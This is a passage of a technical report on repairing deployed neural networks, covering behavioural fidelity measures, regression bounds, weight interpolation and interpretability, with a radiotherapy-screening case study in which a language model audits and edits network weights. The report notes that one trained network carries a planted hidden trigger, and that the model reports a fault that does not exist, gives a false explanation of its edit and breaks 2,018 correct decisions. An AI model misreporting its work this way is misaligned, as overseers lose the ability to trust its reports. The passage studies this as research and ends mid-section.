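# Interpretability, behavioural fidelity and computational cost in repairing deployed models

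## Repairing a model that is already in use

Repairing a machine-learning model means correcting a known fault in it without retraining it from scratch. The need usually arises after deployment, when, for example, a hospital finds that its screening program misses one kind of case, or a chatbot keeps stating an outdated fact. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) gives the example of a collision-avoidance network for aircraft that advises a plane to turn towards an oncoming one. In each case the model mostly works, and its owner wants to preserve what it already does correctly.

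Researchers in software engineering, formal verification and language processing have studied this problem under several names (neural network repair, model fixing, model editing). In this report, a *fault* is a set of inputs on which the model behaves wrongly by a stated standard. An *edit* is a repair that changes existing weights, and a *patch* is one that adds something and leaves those weights unchanged. The *scope* of a repair is the set of inputs on which the owner wants behaviour to change. A *regression* is an input that the original model handled correctly and the repaired model gets wrong.

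### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input may hold the pixels of an image or codes that stand for words, and the output holds scores, often one for each possible answer. Between them are layers of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The number that a unit passes on is its *activation*, which varies with the input.

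If units only multiplied and added, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can, so networks put a simple non-linear function between layers. The most important one in the repair literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is linear across inputs that activate exactly the same units, which makes it possible to prove things about the network.

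Training starts from random weights. An algorithm uses the gradient to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error on a batch of examples. It then moves all the weights a small step that way and repeats. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a limited set of examples.

A small example shows how training data can put a fault into a model's weights. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks of 433 parameters to screen requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. Four rules determine which requests are impossible and must go to a physicist; the rest go to automated planning. In the training data for four pilot networks, every request that broke the rule protecting the jawbone also broke a second rule, a cap on the highest dose. The networks learned to check only the cap,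 which was enough to get those cases right. In the test set, they caught none of the requests that broke only the jawbone rule, but all of the other kinds. A test drawn from the same source as the training data would not have revealed the fault.

### The repair problem

Let f be the model in use. The owner has a list of faulty inputs x₁, …, xₙ with the desired outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and a set K of inputs on which the model should stay as it is. The repair problem is to find a model f′ such that

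- f′(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every faulty input on the list, and
- f′(x) = f(x) for every x in K.

Authors agree on the first condition but vary the second. Fu and Li include only the first in their definition and treat the second as a list of desirable properties. In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) require the smallest possible difference between the labels that the original and repaired models assign to the remaining data. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) relax both conditions, requiring only that the fault rate fall below one threshold and that accuracy on clean data drop by no more than another. This last version is much weaker than it looks, because a model can keep its accuracy while getting different inputs right.

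The first list is also incomplete. A repair that corrects only the reported inputs, and not similar ones, hides the fault without fixing it. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) call this list the failure set and want the repair to help on "similar future cases" as well.

Fu and Li's running example, a network with two units, is enough to show how the two conditions can conflict. The network takes two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, computes z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂, and outputs max(z₁, 0) + max(z₂, 0). The output must lie between 0 and 2 to meet the specification. At the input (0.9, 0.9) the units give 1.7 and 0.9, so the output is 2.6, which is a fault. Fu and Li go on to build a careful repair, but a crude one shows the conflict more clearly. If the owner lowers the weight on the first unit's contribution from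 1 to 0.6, the output at (0.9, 0.9) drops to 1.92, which fixes the reported fault. But the input (1, 1), which nobody had reported, still gives 2.2. Lowering the weight further, to 0.5, brings every output within the specification, but it also changes the output on three quarters of all possible inputs, although only one sixth of them were faulty. For instance, the output at (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0.5, which is a change in behaviour but not a regression, because both values satisfy the specification.

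Changing one weight had all these effects because every input passes through it. In a classifier, the same effect causes regressions. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives an example in which raising a single weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects one misclassified point but makes the network misclassify another. Keeping an edit small therefore does not by itself guarantee that the second condition is met.

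### The set that nobody can list

In the toy network, K is a region that one can draw. In a real model, it contains every input outside the scope that users might ever submit, such as a photograph or a sentence. Nobody can list all these inputs, so people can only sample from them, and nobody has ever looked at the original output for most of them.

The radiotherapy networks show how much a sample can miss. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the weights of the four pilot networks and rewrote between 22 and 36 parameters in each, which restored the jawbone rule. Nusrat and Nusrat then ran each repaired network on 190,778 randomly drawn requests and found no case where the repair had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They drew another 24.7 million and found between 1 and 16 such cases per network. Regressions that rare may be tolerable, but these networks had only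 eight inputs and a written protocol that supplied the right answer to every request, and few owners have a model that small or a protocol that complete.

Describing K by exclusion does not solve the problem either. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) ask developers to declare, before training starts, the region of inputs that an update should affect. Everything outside that region then belongs to K, and samples come from live traffic. They tested this on language models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. When they updated the models for a subject area or a company policy, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the decisions that changed were inside the declared region. Usama and Qadir point out that testing knowledge edits on hand-picked neighbouring prompts does not guarantee against changes outside the region, because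 those prompts are not the traffic that the model serves.

Engineers in industry have met the same obstacle. According to *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), repair can work only on known data, and suppressing regressions on unknown data is "inherently difficult". When the engineers allowed no regressions in either the training or the test data, the number of corrected inputs fell to almost zero, sometimes to one or none.

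Requiring f′ to match f can also preserve other flaws in f. The pilot networks had a second flaw, which nobody had planted and Claude did not report. When a request's only problem was a missing anatomical structure, the networks still sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. A repair of the jawbone rule that matched the original perfectly everywhere else would have preserved this flaw.

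### Reasons against full retraining

The alternative to repairing a model is to fix the training data and train a new one. The usual objection is that this takes too much computation, but that depends on the model's size. The objection doesn't apply to a network of 433 parameters, for which Nusrat and Nusrat needed about three seconds per fine-tuning run. The language models that Usama and Qadir updated have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and training one of that size from scratch takes far more computation.

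The owner of a deployed model often lacks the data it was trained on. Fu and Li mention networks bought from a third party and networks trained on private records, and in both cases the owner may have only the weights. Even an owner with all the data may not know what to change in them. Tanno and colleagues trace many failures to wrong labels, outliers and skewed selection, and note that nobody knows in advance which examples are responsible. Retraining on the same data would probably reproduce the fault. Finding the harmful examples takes time and scarce expertise, and meanwhile the owner must either leave the faulty model running or switch it off.

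Some faults arise after training, when engineers move a model into a new system. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) study such faults in vision models in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* Images may arrive with the colour channels in a different order, or a converter may store a block of weights with its axes swapped. The model still runs and its outputs look plausible. Retraining would be a poor remedy because the original weights were sound. Reordering the matching weights in the first layer, for instance, is enough to correct reversed colour channels.

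Replacing a model can also mean getting it approved again. Hospitals commission a model by running it on cases with known answers before anyone uses it on patients, and they have to repeat this for a new model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) says that the owner must test the whole system against a frozen record of its earlier behaviour before redeploying a retrained model, because retraining overwrites every weight. This is a weaker argument for repair than it may seem, since Nusrat and Nusrat say that their repaired networks would need commissioning again too, even where the edit changed only three parameters. The EU AI Act exempts certain changes from a new assessment if the original assessment already provided for them, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets device makers file a plan for later modifications.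 But Usama and Qadir argue that both arrangements presuppose evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer said it would, and the owner cannot list every case that such evidence would have to cover.

The last reason, and the one most often forgotten, is that retraining produces a different model. Training begins from random weights and takes its examples in random order, so, as Tanno and colleagues warn, the new model may differ drastically from the original and may lack properties worth keeping. *NNrepair* (2021) describes this as wasting the effort of the original training. A changed model can also mislead the people who work with it. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, give the example of doctors who have learned where a diagnostic system tends to fail. An update that is more accurate on average but fails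 in new places can lead them to misdiagnose, because their experience no longer applies.

This last objection applies equally to careless repairs. You et al. cite an interview study in which practitioners explained why industry does not use the published fixing methods. They distrusted the evaluations, which each used a different set-up and in some cases used the test data to make the fix. They also feared that correcting errors would damage other properties of the model, such as its robustness to small changes in the input.

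### Where a repair can act

The literature sorts repairs in several ways. Fu and Li, and after them *QNNRepair* (2023), distinguish retraining, direct changes to weights, and additions to the network. You and colleagues sort by grain, into whole-model, layer and neuron level. Sorting by the place where the repair acts takes in both schemes, and it also has room for repairs that never touch the network:

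- All weights. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled requests changed 432 or all 433 of the parameters in each radiotherapy network.
- A few weights. In networks that had learned to overlook missing structures, Claude restored the rule by changing a single parameter.
- Internal activations. A method called IDNN, which Sun and colleagues describe, finds the neurons responsible for a fault and freezes their outputs.
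- An added module. In network patching, as *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) summarises it, a second classifier estimates for each input whether a patch should apply.
- The input or the instructions. The operator of a chatbot adds a line to its standing instructions telling it not to quote last year's prices.

These categories overlap. A correction unit attached to a damaged filter, for example, is an added module that works by altering activations. Some repairs also change all the weights without training. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports on an object detector that had lost some of its abilities through narrow fine-tuning and was repaired by mixing the original weights back in. Where a repair is made still matters in practice, because the owner can remove a patch but can undo an edit only with a saved copy of the old weights.

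### Three quantities and a claim

Three properties let us compare such different repairs. *Interpretability* is how well a person can tell what the repair changed, why it works and what else it will affect. *Behavioural fidelity* is how closely the repaired model matches the original on inputs outside the scope. *Computational cost* is the computation the owner uses once to find, make and check the repair, plus any the repair adds each time the model is used.

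The claim to be tested is that improving any one of interpretability, behavioural fidelity and computational cost means giving something up on another. Versions of this claim are common. In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) write that repairs based on causal analysis must balance robustness, interpretability and predictive accuracy, and that the analysis itself often requires a lot of computation. Sun et al. see a trade-off between precision and scale, because methods with mathematical guarantees struggle on large networks, while methods that can handle large networks often cannot locate the fault precisely. You et al. compared 16 methods under one set-up and found none that corrected the most errors while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and compatibility with the old model. These findings concern existing methods, so they do not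 show that a better method is impossible, and none of the studies measures exactly the three properties in the claim.

The radiotherapy networks only partly fit the claim. Claude repaired 16 networks in the main experiment, changing a median of three parameters, few enough for a physicist to read and check. In 14 of them, it broke no correct decision among about 420,000. Fine-tuning on the networks' own training schedule changed practically every parameter and broke a median of three decisions. So the edits were easier to understand and did slightly less damage, but they took a large language model minutes to tens of minutes per network, while fine-tuning took three seconds.

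## What it means to keep the original behaviour

Behavioural fidelity compares the repaired model f′ with the original f on the same out-of-scope input x, whether or not the original output was right. Accuracy compares one model's outputs with the right answers. Success on the fault is accuracy on only the inputs the owner set out to correct. Robustness compares one model's outputs on two inputs, x and a slightly altered copy, such as a blurred photograph.

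A repair can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an untouched copy of f has perfect fidelity but corrects nothing. In *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) edited image classifiers in several ways and found that every method tended to make them less robust to corrupted images. A model can lose robustness this way without doing worse on ordinary tests, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats the two kinds of regression, in robustness and in ordinary performance, separately.

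Fidelity is most easily confused with accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied compressed language models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. Compression should leave a model's behaviour unchanged, just as a repair should outside its scope. Across six compression schemes, accuracy changed by at most 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong.

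Gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, which therefore change more easily. This offsets the fact that a wrong answer to a four-choice question, when it changes, has only about one chance in three of becoming right. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, 5.0 per cent of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

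### Measures of fidelity

The *negative flip rate* (NFR) counts regressions. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define it for N test inputs xᵢ with right answers yᵢ:

NFR = (1/N) × the number of tests with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f′(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

Some papers use a different denominator, so their figures may not be comparable with others. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of tests that the old model got right. They gave 3,000 exam questions to the language model Qwen2.5 and to its successor, Qwen3. Qwen3 failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, a rate of 29.3 per cent by their definition and 12.2 per cent by the one above.

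The NFR also depends on how many errors the models make, because f′ cannot have more regressions than errors. To compare across datasets, Yan and colleagues divide the NFR by (1 − e) × e′, where e and e′ are the error rates of the old and new models. That product is the NFR we would expect if the two models made their mistakes independently.

The *agreement rate* counts every input on which the two models give the same output:

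agreement = (1/N) × the number of tests with f′(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)

Measuring how often the two models disagree requires no correct answers, so an owner can do it on live traffic by running both models side by side. However, this measure treats a correction, a regression and a change from one wrong answer to another as equally bad. Dutta and colleagues don't count changes between wrong answers as flips. Including them would raise their multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40 per cent.

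Both measures look only at the final answer. A classifier or language model gives each possible output a probability, and the probabilities can shift a good deal before the top answer changes. If p holds the original model's probabilities for one input and q the repaired model's, two common measures of the shift are

total variation = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

where the sums run over all possible outputs v. Suppose the original gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4. If a repair moves these to 0.52 and 0.48, the total variation is 0.08 and the KL divergence about 0.013, and the answer is still "yes". At 0.49 and 0.51 they are 0.11 and 0.024, and the answer has flipped.

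Total variation tracks changed decisions more closely than KL divergence does. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models. The share of tokens (words or parts of words) for which the model's first choice changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the disturbance, and the factor for converting it into changed decisions varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of compression methods across different models and texts, the method with the lower KL divergence changed more decisions in 11 per cent of cases, while the method with the lower total variation did so in 1 per cent.

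These ratios may not hold for repairs. Felicio found that compression disturbs a model's choices much as random noise does, whereas a repair changes particular outputs in a chosen direction. Felicio also had both models read the same text at every step, but when a model continues from its own output, one changed word can alter everything after it.

For language models, researchers often measure *performance on unrelated tasks*. They pick K tests on subjects far from the repair, score both models on each, and average the changes:

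average change = (1/K) × Σ (score of f′ on task k − score of f on task k)

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) plots this average against accuracy on the newly taught task to show the trade-off between them. The average depends on which tasks are included. Fine-tuning can damage a model's robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), and a set of trivia tests would miss that damage. Averaging accuracies also lets gains hide losses, both within a task and between tasks, so the measure is a poor substitute for counting flips.

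The choice between NFR and agreement depends on what the owner wants to keep. Yan and colleagues want a new model to imitate the old one "only when it is right", and the NFR suits that purpose better. Strict fidelity is agreement on out-of-scope inputs, and regressions are the disagreements that do harm by the stated standard. An owner can also treat the NFR as a limit. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does so for a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions about images. It counts declining a question the model used to answer correctly as a loss, and accounts for those losses when setting the threshold for declining.

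### Accuracy as a balance of gains and losses

In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues sort test inputs into four groups: errors the repair corrects, errors it leaves, right answers it breaks, and right answers it keeps. Accuracy rises whenever the repair corrects more errors than it introduces, so a repaired model can be more accurate overall and still fail on inputs that the original handled correctly.

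Let a be the original accuracy on N tests and r the repair rate, the share of the original errors that the repair corrects. The original model makes (1 − a)N errors, so the repair corrects r(1 − a)N of them. It breaks NFR × N right answers. The repaired model therefore gets aN + r(1 − a)N − NFR × N tests right. Subtracting the original aN and dividing by N gives

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − NFR

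A model that is 90 per cent accurate makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 tests. Suppose a repair corrects 200 of them and breaks 150 answers that were right. Then r is 0.2 and the NFR is 0.015, so accuracy changes by 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.015 = 0.005. The owner sees accuracy rise from 90 to 90.5 per cent, but 1.5 per cent of all inputs now get a wrong answer instead of a right one. A second repair that corrects 50 errors and breaks nothing would produce the same rise.

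The identity also shows that regressions matter more when the original model is more accurate. At 99 per cent accuracy, correcting half of all errors gains only 0.5 percentage points, and an NFR of 0.5 per cent cancels that gain.

The Qwen results show that a small net change can combine large gains and losses. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions. Qwen3 failed 365 questions that its predecessor had answered correctly, so it must have gained about 428, roughly a quarter of those its predecessor had failed. However, Qwen3 was a new version rather than a repair, and the test was hard enough that the older model failed most of it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the older model could mostly solve, Qwen3 lost only 31 of 1,196 right answers.

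Regressions follow patterns, which can help an owner find them. Ishimoto and colleagues repaired small image classifiers with Arachne, a method that finds the weights most responsible for a fault and adjusts them by search. The repairs tended to break right answers where the model had spread its probability over several labels. Using four signs of this kind, two of which require knowing the right answer, they could rank a broken input above an unbroken one about 93 per cent of the time. For language models, the pattern depends on the task. Sheng and Lu ranked inputs by the old model's lack of confidence alone. This put a regression above a kept answer 74 to 84 per cent of the time on the exam questions, but 44 to 64 per cent of the time on one set of programming problems. Chance would give 50 per cent.

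### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the owner runs n tests and finds no regressions. Let p be the true chance that a randomly drawn input regresses. The probability that n independent tests all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, so the regression rate is at most about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If 10,000 tests find no regressions, the rate could still be as high as 3 in every 10,000 requests, or 300 a day for a service that handles a million requests a day.

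For the repaired radiotherapy networks, a test with no regressions gave a correct upper bound on the regression rate, but the rate was not zero. Nusrat and Nusrat saw no regressions in 190,778 requests, which put the rate below about 1.6 in 100,000. In a much larger sample, they then found a few regressions in every network, at rates well under that figure.

The 3/n calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so ten rewordings of one question count for little more than one test. It also assumes that the owner did not use the same tests to choose the repair. If the owner tries fifty candidate repairs and keeps one because it passes every test, the calculation no longer applies.

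Most importantly, the bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If 100 of the 10,000 tests concern children, the limit for children is 3 per cent, not 0.03 per cent. If none do, the tests give no limit for children. Usama and Qadir criticise the practice of testing on a hand-picked list of prompts close to an edit. Such a list is not a sample of the inputs the model will receive in service, so a perfect score on it cannot be used to estimate the regression rate there.

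### An audit of policy repair

Totals can also mislead when a model makes a series of decisions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, repaired a hotel's pricing policy in a simulator. The policy was a table that set a price for each combination of time, rooms sold and market conditions. Initially, every price in the table was the same. The repairers had to bring the policy closer to a benchmark, a fixed pricing rule that they could not see. They received only a summary for each of 12 regions of the table, showing how often the policy used each price compared with the benchmark.

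One repairer, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made 2,500 proposals. Another, a tree search, tried 500 candidates by mechanical rules. A third method converted the summaries directly into a table. Zhu and Chang then ran each finished policy through 5,000 new booking episodes.

Zhu and Chang measured the distance between two price distributions p and q as Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, which runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the total variation. The pooled distance combines all episodes. The episode distance compares prices within each episode and then averages the results. For the same-situation distance, they put the repaired policy in the situations that the benchmark had encountered.

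| Policy | Revenue per available room | Pooled distance | Episode distance | Same-situation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct conversion | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language model | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |

Tree search made the best repair by pooled distance, but that repair earned less than the policy it was supposed to improve. A later search with up to 2,500 candidates reduced the pooled distance to 0.074, but its revenue of 99.70 was still below the starting point. Zhu and Chang also gave the language model summaries with the regions shuffled, in a smaller run of 200 proposals. The pooled distance was 0.294, almost as good as with true summaries, but revenue fell to 94.30.

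A pooled figure can miss changes in individual cases, just as accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions flip. If half of all nights are busy, a hotel that charges 100 on quiet nights and 200 on busy ones has the same mix of prices as a hotel that does the reverse. This kind of distance is also a poor test of tree search's repairs, because tree search was set up to reduce it.

The same-situation distance comes closest to the definition of fidelity because it compares both policies in the same situations, and it too ranked the money-losing tree search first. It still compares price mixes within 12 regions rather than single decisions, so errors inside a region can cancel. The result also means that resembling a good policy doesn't guarantee good performance, so an owner has to check both. This evidence comes from one simulator and one main run. The distances were also measured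 to a benchmark that the repair was meant to approach, whereas fidelity concerns distance from the model under repair, but errors would cancel in the same way in either case.

Policies raise a further difficulty, because each action changes the situations that follow. The owner must decide whether to compare the two policies in the situations the original would have reached or in those the repaired one reaches. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, compare whole trajectories. In their system, a safety controller takes over from the learned controller before an accident can happen. They retrain the learned controller on the new safe examples that the original would have been most likely to produce, so that it needs fewer interventions and otherwise drives much as before.

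### Hard cases

Some original behaviour is right for the wrong reason. The pilot radiotherapy networks correctly stopped requests that broke both the jawbone rule and the dose cap, but they checked only the cap. The repair could add the missing rule and leave those decisions unchanged. In other cases the wrong reason is the fault that needs repair. Suppose a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass around them, and the owner removes its reliance on grass. Some pictures in which the cow is barely visible will now get a wrong label. Each counts as a regression, although the original model had no good reason for its correct answer.

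It still seems best to count these cases, since a user who used to get the right label no longer does. But the owner should include them in the repair's scope from the start, because the repair was bound to affect every picture the network had labelled based on the grass. Identifying those pictures requires knowing what the network was using, which counting outputs doesn't reveal.

A second difficulty comes from users who have adapted to an error. If a model overestimates delivery times by two days, a shop may have written a program that subtracts two. Correcting the model then makes the shop's promises wrong. The NFR does not capture this harm, because the model's own answers have improved, and the strict definition of fidelity excludes it because the change lies within the scope. Yan and colleagues warn that even an update that is better on average can break software built on the old model's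 outputs, and say this is why companies update trained models only sporadically. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) make similar points about disruption downstream. An owner can limit the damage only by acting outside f′, either by announcing the repair or by finding out who depends on the fault.

Two models trained from the same recipe disagree with each other, so retraining is not a neutral reference for judging a repair. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate on the ImageNet collection of photographs, but they gave different answers on 10.4 per cent of the images. If those differences were split equally between gains and losses, replacing one copy with the other would cause an NFR of 5.2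 per cent without improving accuracy.

A fresh sample of training data has a similar effect, even if the owner collects it in the same way (*Observational Multiplicity*, 2025). *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) separates this source of disagreement from the randomness of training itself.

Developers can reduce the disagreement if they set out to. Yan and colleagues trained a smaller network twice and measured an NFR of 6.44 per cent. When they also trained the second network to match the first one's outputs, with extra weight on the images the first had got right, the NFR fell to 2.35 per cent and the error rate hardly changed. Averaging the outputs of many networks, for both the old model and the new, lowered the NFR to 1.70 per cent but required about sixteen times as many parameters. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid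 Models* (2025) reports that using as few as five models, with the option to abstain, substantially reduces such conflicts.

This gives a useful baseline for repair, because a repair is more faithful than retraining from the same recipe if it breaks less of the original behaviour. It also weakens the case for fidelity a little, because some of what a repair preserves is an accident of the random starting weights, and in a medical model that accident may decide a patient's result. Such behaviour is worth keeping if people have come to rely on that particular model, but otherwise the owner loses little by letting it change.

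### Mixing original and edited weights

An owner who finds that an edit does too much damage can apply part of it. If W stands for the original weights and W′ for the edited ones, *weight interpolation* builds a model with the weights

(1 − α)W + αW′

where α runs from 0, the original model, to 1, the full edit. Every value in between costs one averaging of the weights and a round of tests, with no further training.

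Brown and colleagues tried this in 2023 on image classifiers they had edited for narrow tasks, such as recognising vehicles on snow. As α rose, accuracy on the new task went up and accuracy on ImageNet generally went down. Other researchers had already seen this trade-off after fine-tuning all the layers of a model, and Brown and colleagues also found it after editing a single layer.

The curves of one accuracy against the other were roughly concave, which makes the method worth using. An owner could instead send a random share of inputs to the edited model and the rest to the original, which would produce a straight line between the two end points. A concave curve lies above that line, so mixing the weights keeps more of both abilities than splitting the inputs. Robustness also generally fell as the weights moved towards those of the edited model. For some layers, though, changing that layer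 alone kept more accuracy on a harder set of images than fine-tuning the whole network did, at least for part of the range of α.

These experiments measured the original behaviour by its accuracy, which can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) uses interpolation to try to minimise the NFR itself while keeping the updated model's accuracy. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) applies interpolation to a model that handles both images and text, mixing the original weights back in after each new task. In 2026, the same method restored lost abilities in the object detector mentioned earlier.

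Other methods set the balance during training. According to *Forgetting in Language Models*, mixing some of the original training data into fine-tuning greatly reduces what a model forgets, but this requires having that data or something close to it. Taking smaller training steps also reduces forgetting, but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* found that the model then learns the new task less well. When developers add new classes to a classifier, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* preserves the margin by which right answers outscore wrong ones, but warns that this may make the model learn the new classes poorly.

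Partial edits suit faults that are a matter of degree, but not rules that must hold for every input. For example, the output of Fu and Li's two-unit network had to stay at or below 2, and lowering one weight from 1 to 0.5 achieved this everywhere. Setting α to 0.5 lowers the weight only to 0.75. This halves the unwanted change at the input (0, 1), where the output is 0.75 instead of the 0.5 given by the full edit, but the output at the reported fault, (0.9, 0.9), is still 2.175. At (1, 1), the output exceeds 2 for every α below 1.

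## What it means to understand a repair

Tests show how a repaired model behaved on particular inputs. They do not show why it behaved that way or what it will do with an input that nobody has tried. To judge that, someone has to understand the change itself. People call a repair interpretable in four different senses:

- It is *small*: it changes few enough numbers for a person to read them all.
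- It is *located*: it changes parts of the model that have a known role.
- It is *statable*: a person can describe the change in words or a short formula.
- It is *predictable*: a person can tell in advance which inputs will get a different output.

Owners need predictability most and tend to take the other three as signs of it, although each of the four can hold without the others.

Small edits can have large, unforeseen effects. When Claude audited one of the radiotherapy networks with no planted fault, it reported a fault anyway and changed two parameters to correct it. Nusrat and Nusrat found that this edit turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones. A physicist could have read the two changed parameters in seconds, but the explanation that came with them was false.

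A repair can also be hard to understand even when the role of the changed part is well known. *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair* (Aluguvelly, 2026) describes repairs to SmolVLM-256M, a model that answers questions about images. The original model correctly answered only about 16 per cent of questions about the relative positions of two shapes. Further training of one block of the projector, the part that passes image information to the language part, raised this to between 69 and 97 per cent. However, the training did not explain what any of the block's 16,384 weights does.

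A repair by weight interpolation can be described completely in one sentence, such as "Move every weight a third of the way back to its original value." But the change affects the whole model, and we can find out which abilities come back only by testing it.

An owner can sometimes predict a repair's effects without reading any weights. Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability that a policy meets a requirement. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a repair that made a policy violate a requirement to keep fuel in reserve. A second repair, based on the checker's results, made the policy meet the requirement again.

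Some repairs combine several of these properties. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra repaired a robot controller that failed on certain wordings of familiar tasks. The repair changed less than 0.004 per cent of the controller's parameters, in a few rows tied to particular words. The controller's success rate on 765 new wordings rose from 86.3 to 92.0 per cent, and outcomes changed only for instructions that contained those words.

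A description of a repair can also be more useful than the weights it produces. In *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each edit as a program that computes new weights from the old ones. Rerunning the program on a separately trained network also works, but copying the new weights into that network does not.

### A network with four rules

We can examine all four senses together in the radiotherapy study. Each request consists of eight numbers. Doses are in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation, and volumes are in cubic centimetres (cc). The *target* is the region the treatment should irradiate.

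| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage goal | Dose that at least 95% of the target must receive | 55 to 78 Gy |
| Hot-spot cap | Highest dose allowed in the target's hottest spot | 54 to 81 Gy |
| Jawbone limit | Dose that at most 0.1 cc of jawbone may exceed | 45 to 85 Gy |
| Jawbone in target | Volume of jawbone inside the target | 0 to 28 cc |
| Target volume | Volume of the whole target | 80 to 400 cc |
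| Cord limit | Highest dose allowed to the spinal cord | 38 to 50 Gy |
| Cord floor | Lowest maximum cord dose the patient's anatomy permits | 18 to 58 Gy |
| Missing structure | Whether any goal refers to a structure that the plan lacks (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 0 or 1 |

A request must go to a physicist if at least one of four rules applies:

- Cap rule: coverage goal > hot-spot cap.
- Jawbone rule: forced volume > 0.1 cc and coverage goal > jawbone limit, where forced volume = jawbone in target − 0.05 × target volume.
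- Cord rule: cord limit < cord floor.
- Missing-structure rule: missing structure = 1.

The jawbone rule is the only one with two conditions. A plan may leave at most 5 per cent of the target below the coverage goal, so if the jawbone takes up more than 5 per cent of the target, the excess must receive the full dose. Nusrat and Nusrat give the example of a request that no plan can satisfy, for 66.5 Gy with a jawbone limit of 53.1 Gy and a forced volume of 7.8 cc. The study did not count disagreements within 0.3 Gy or 0.3 cc of a threshold.

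The network has two layers of 16 ReLU units and one output score. Requests that score above zero go to a physicist. The first layer has 8 × 16 weights and 16 biases, the second has 16 × 16 weights and 16 biases, and the output has 16 weights and one bias, for a total of 433 parameters.

For the main experiment, Nusrat and Nusrat trained 21 networks, three of each of seven kinds. Four kinds each had one hidden rule, which in the training data applied only together with a partner rule, as in the pilot networks. The fifth kind learned an outdated cord rule that was off by 3 Gy. The sixth had a *hidden trigger*, a narrow condition that switches on wrong behaviour. Its training labels assigned requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cc. The seventh kind had no fault.

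Claude received the protocol in English and the weights as printed numbers. It had no data and could not run code or the network. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, describe any deviation as a condition on the inputs, and return the smallest set of changes that would correct it.

### How the jawbone edit works

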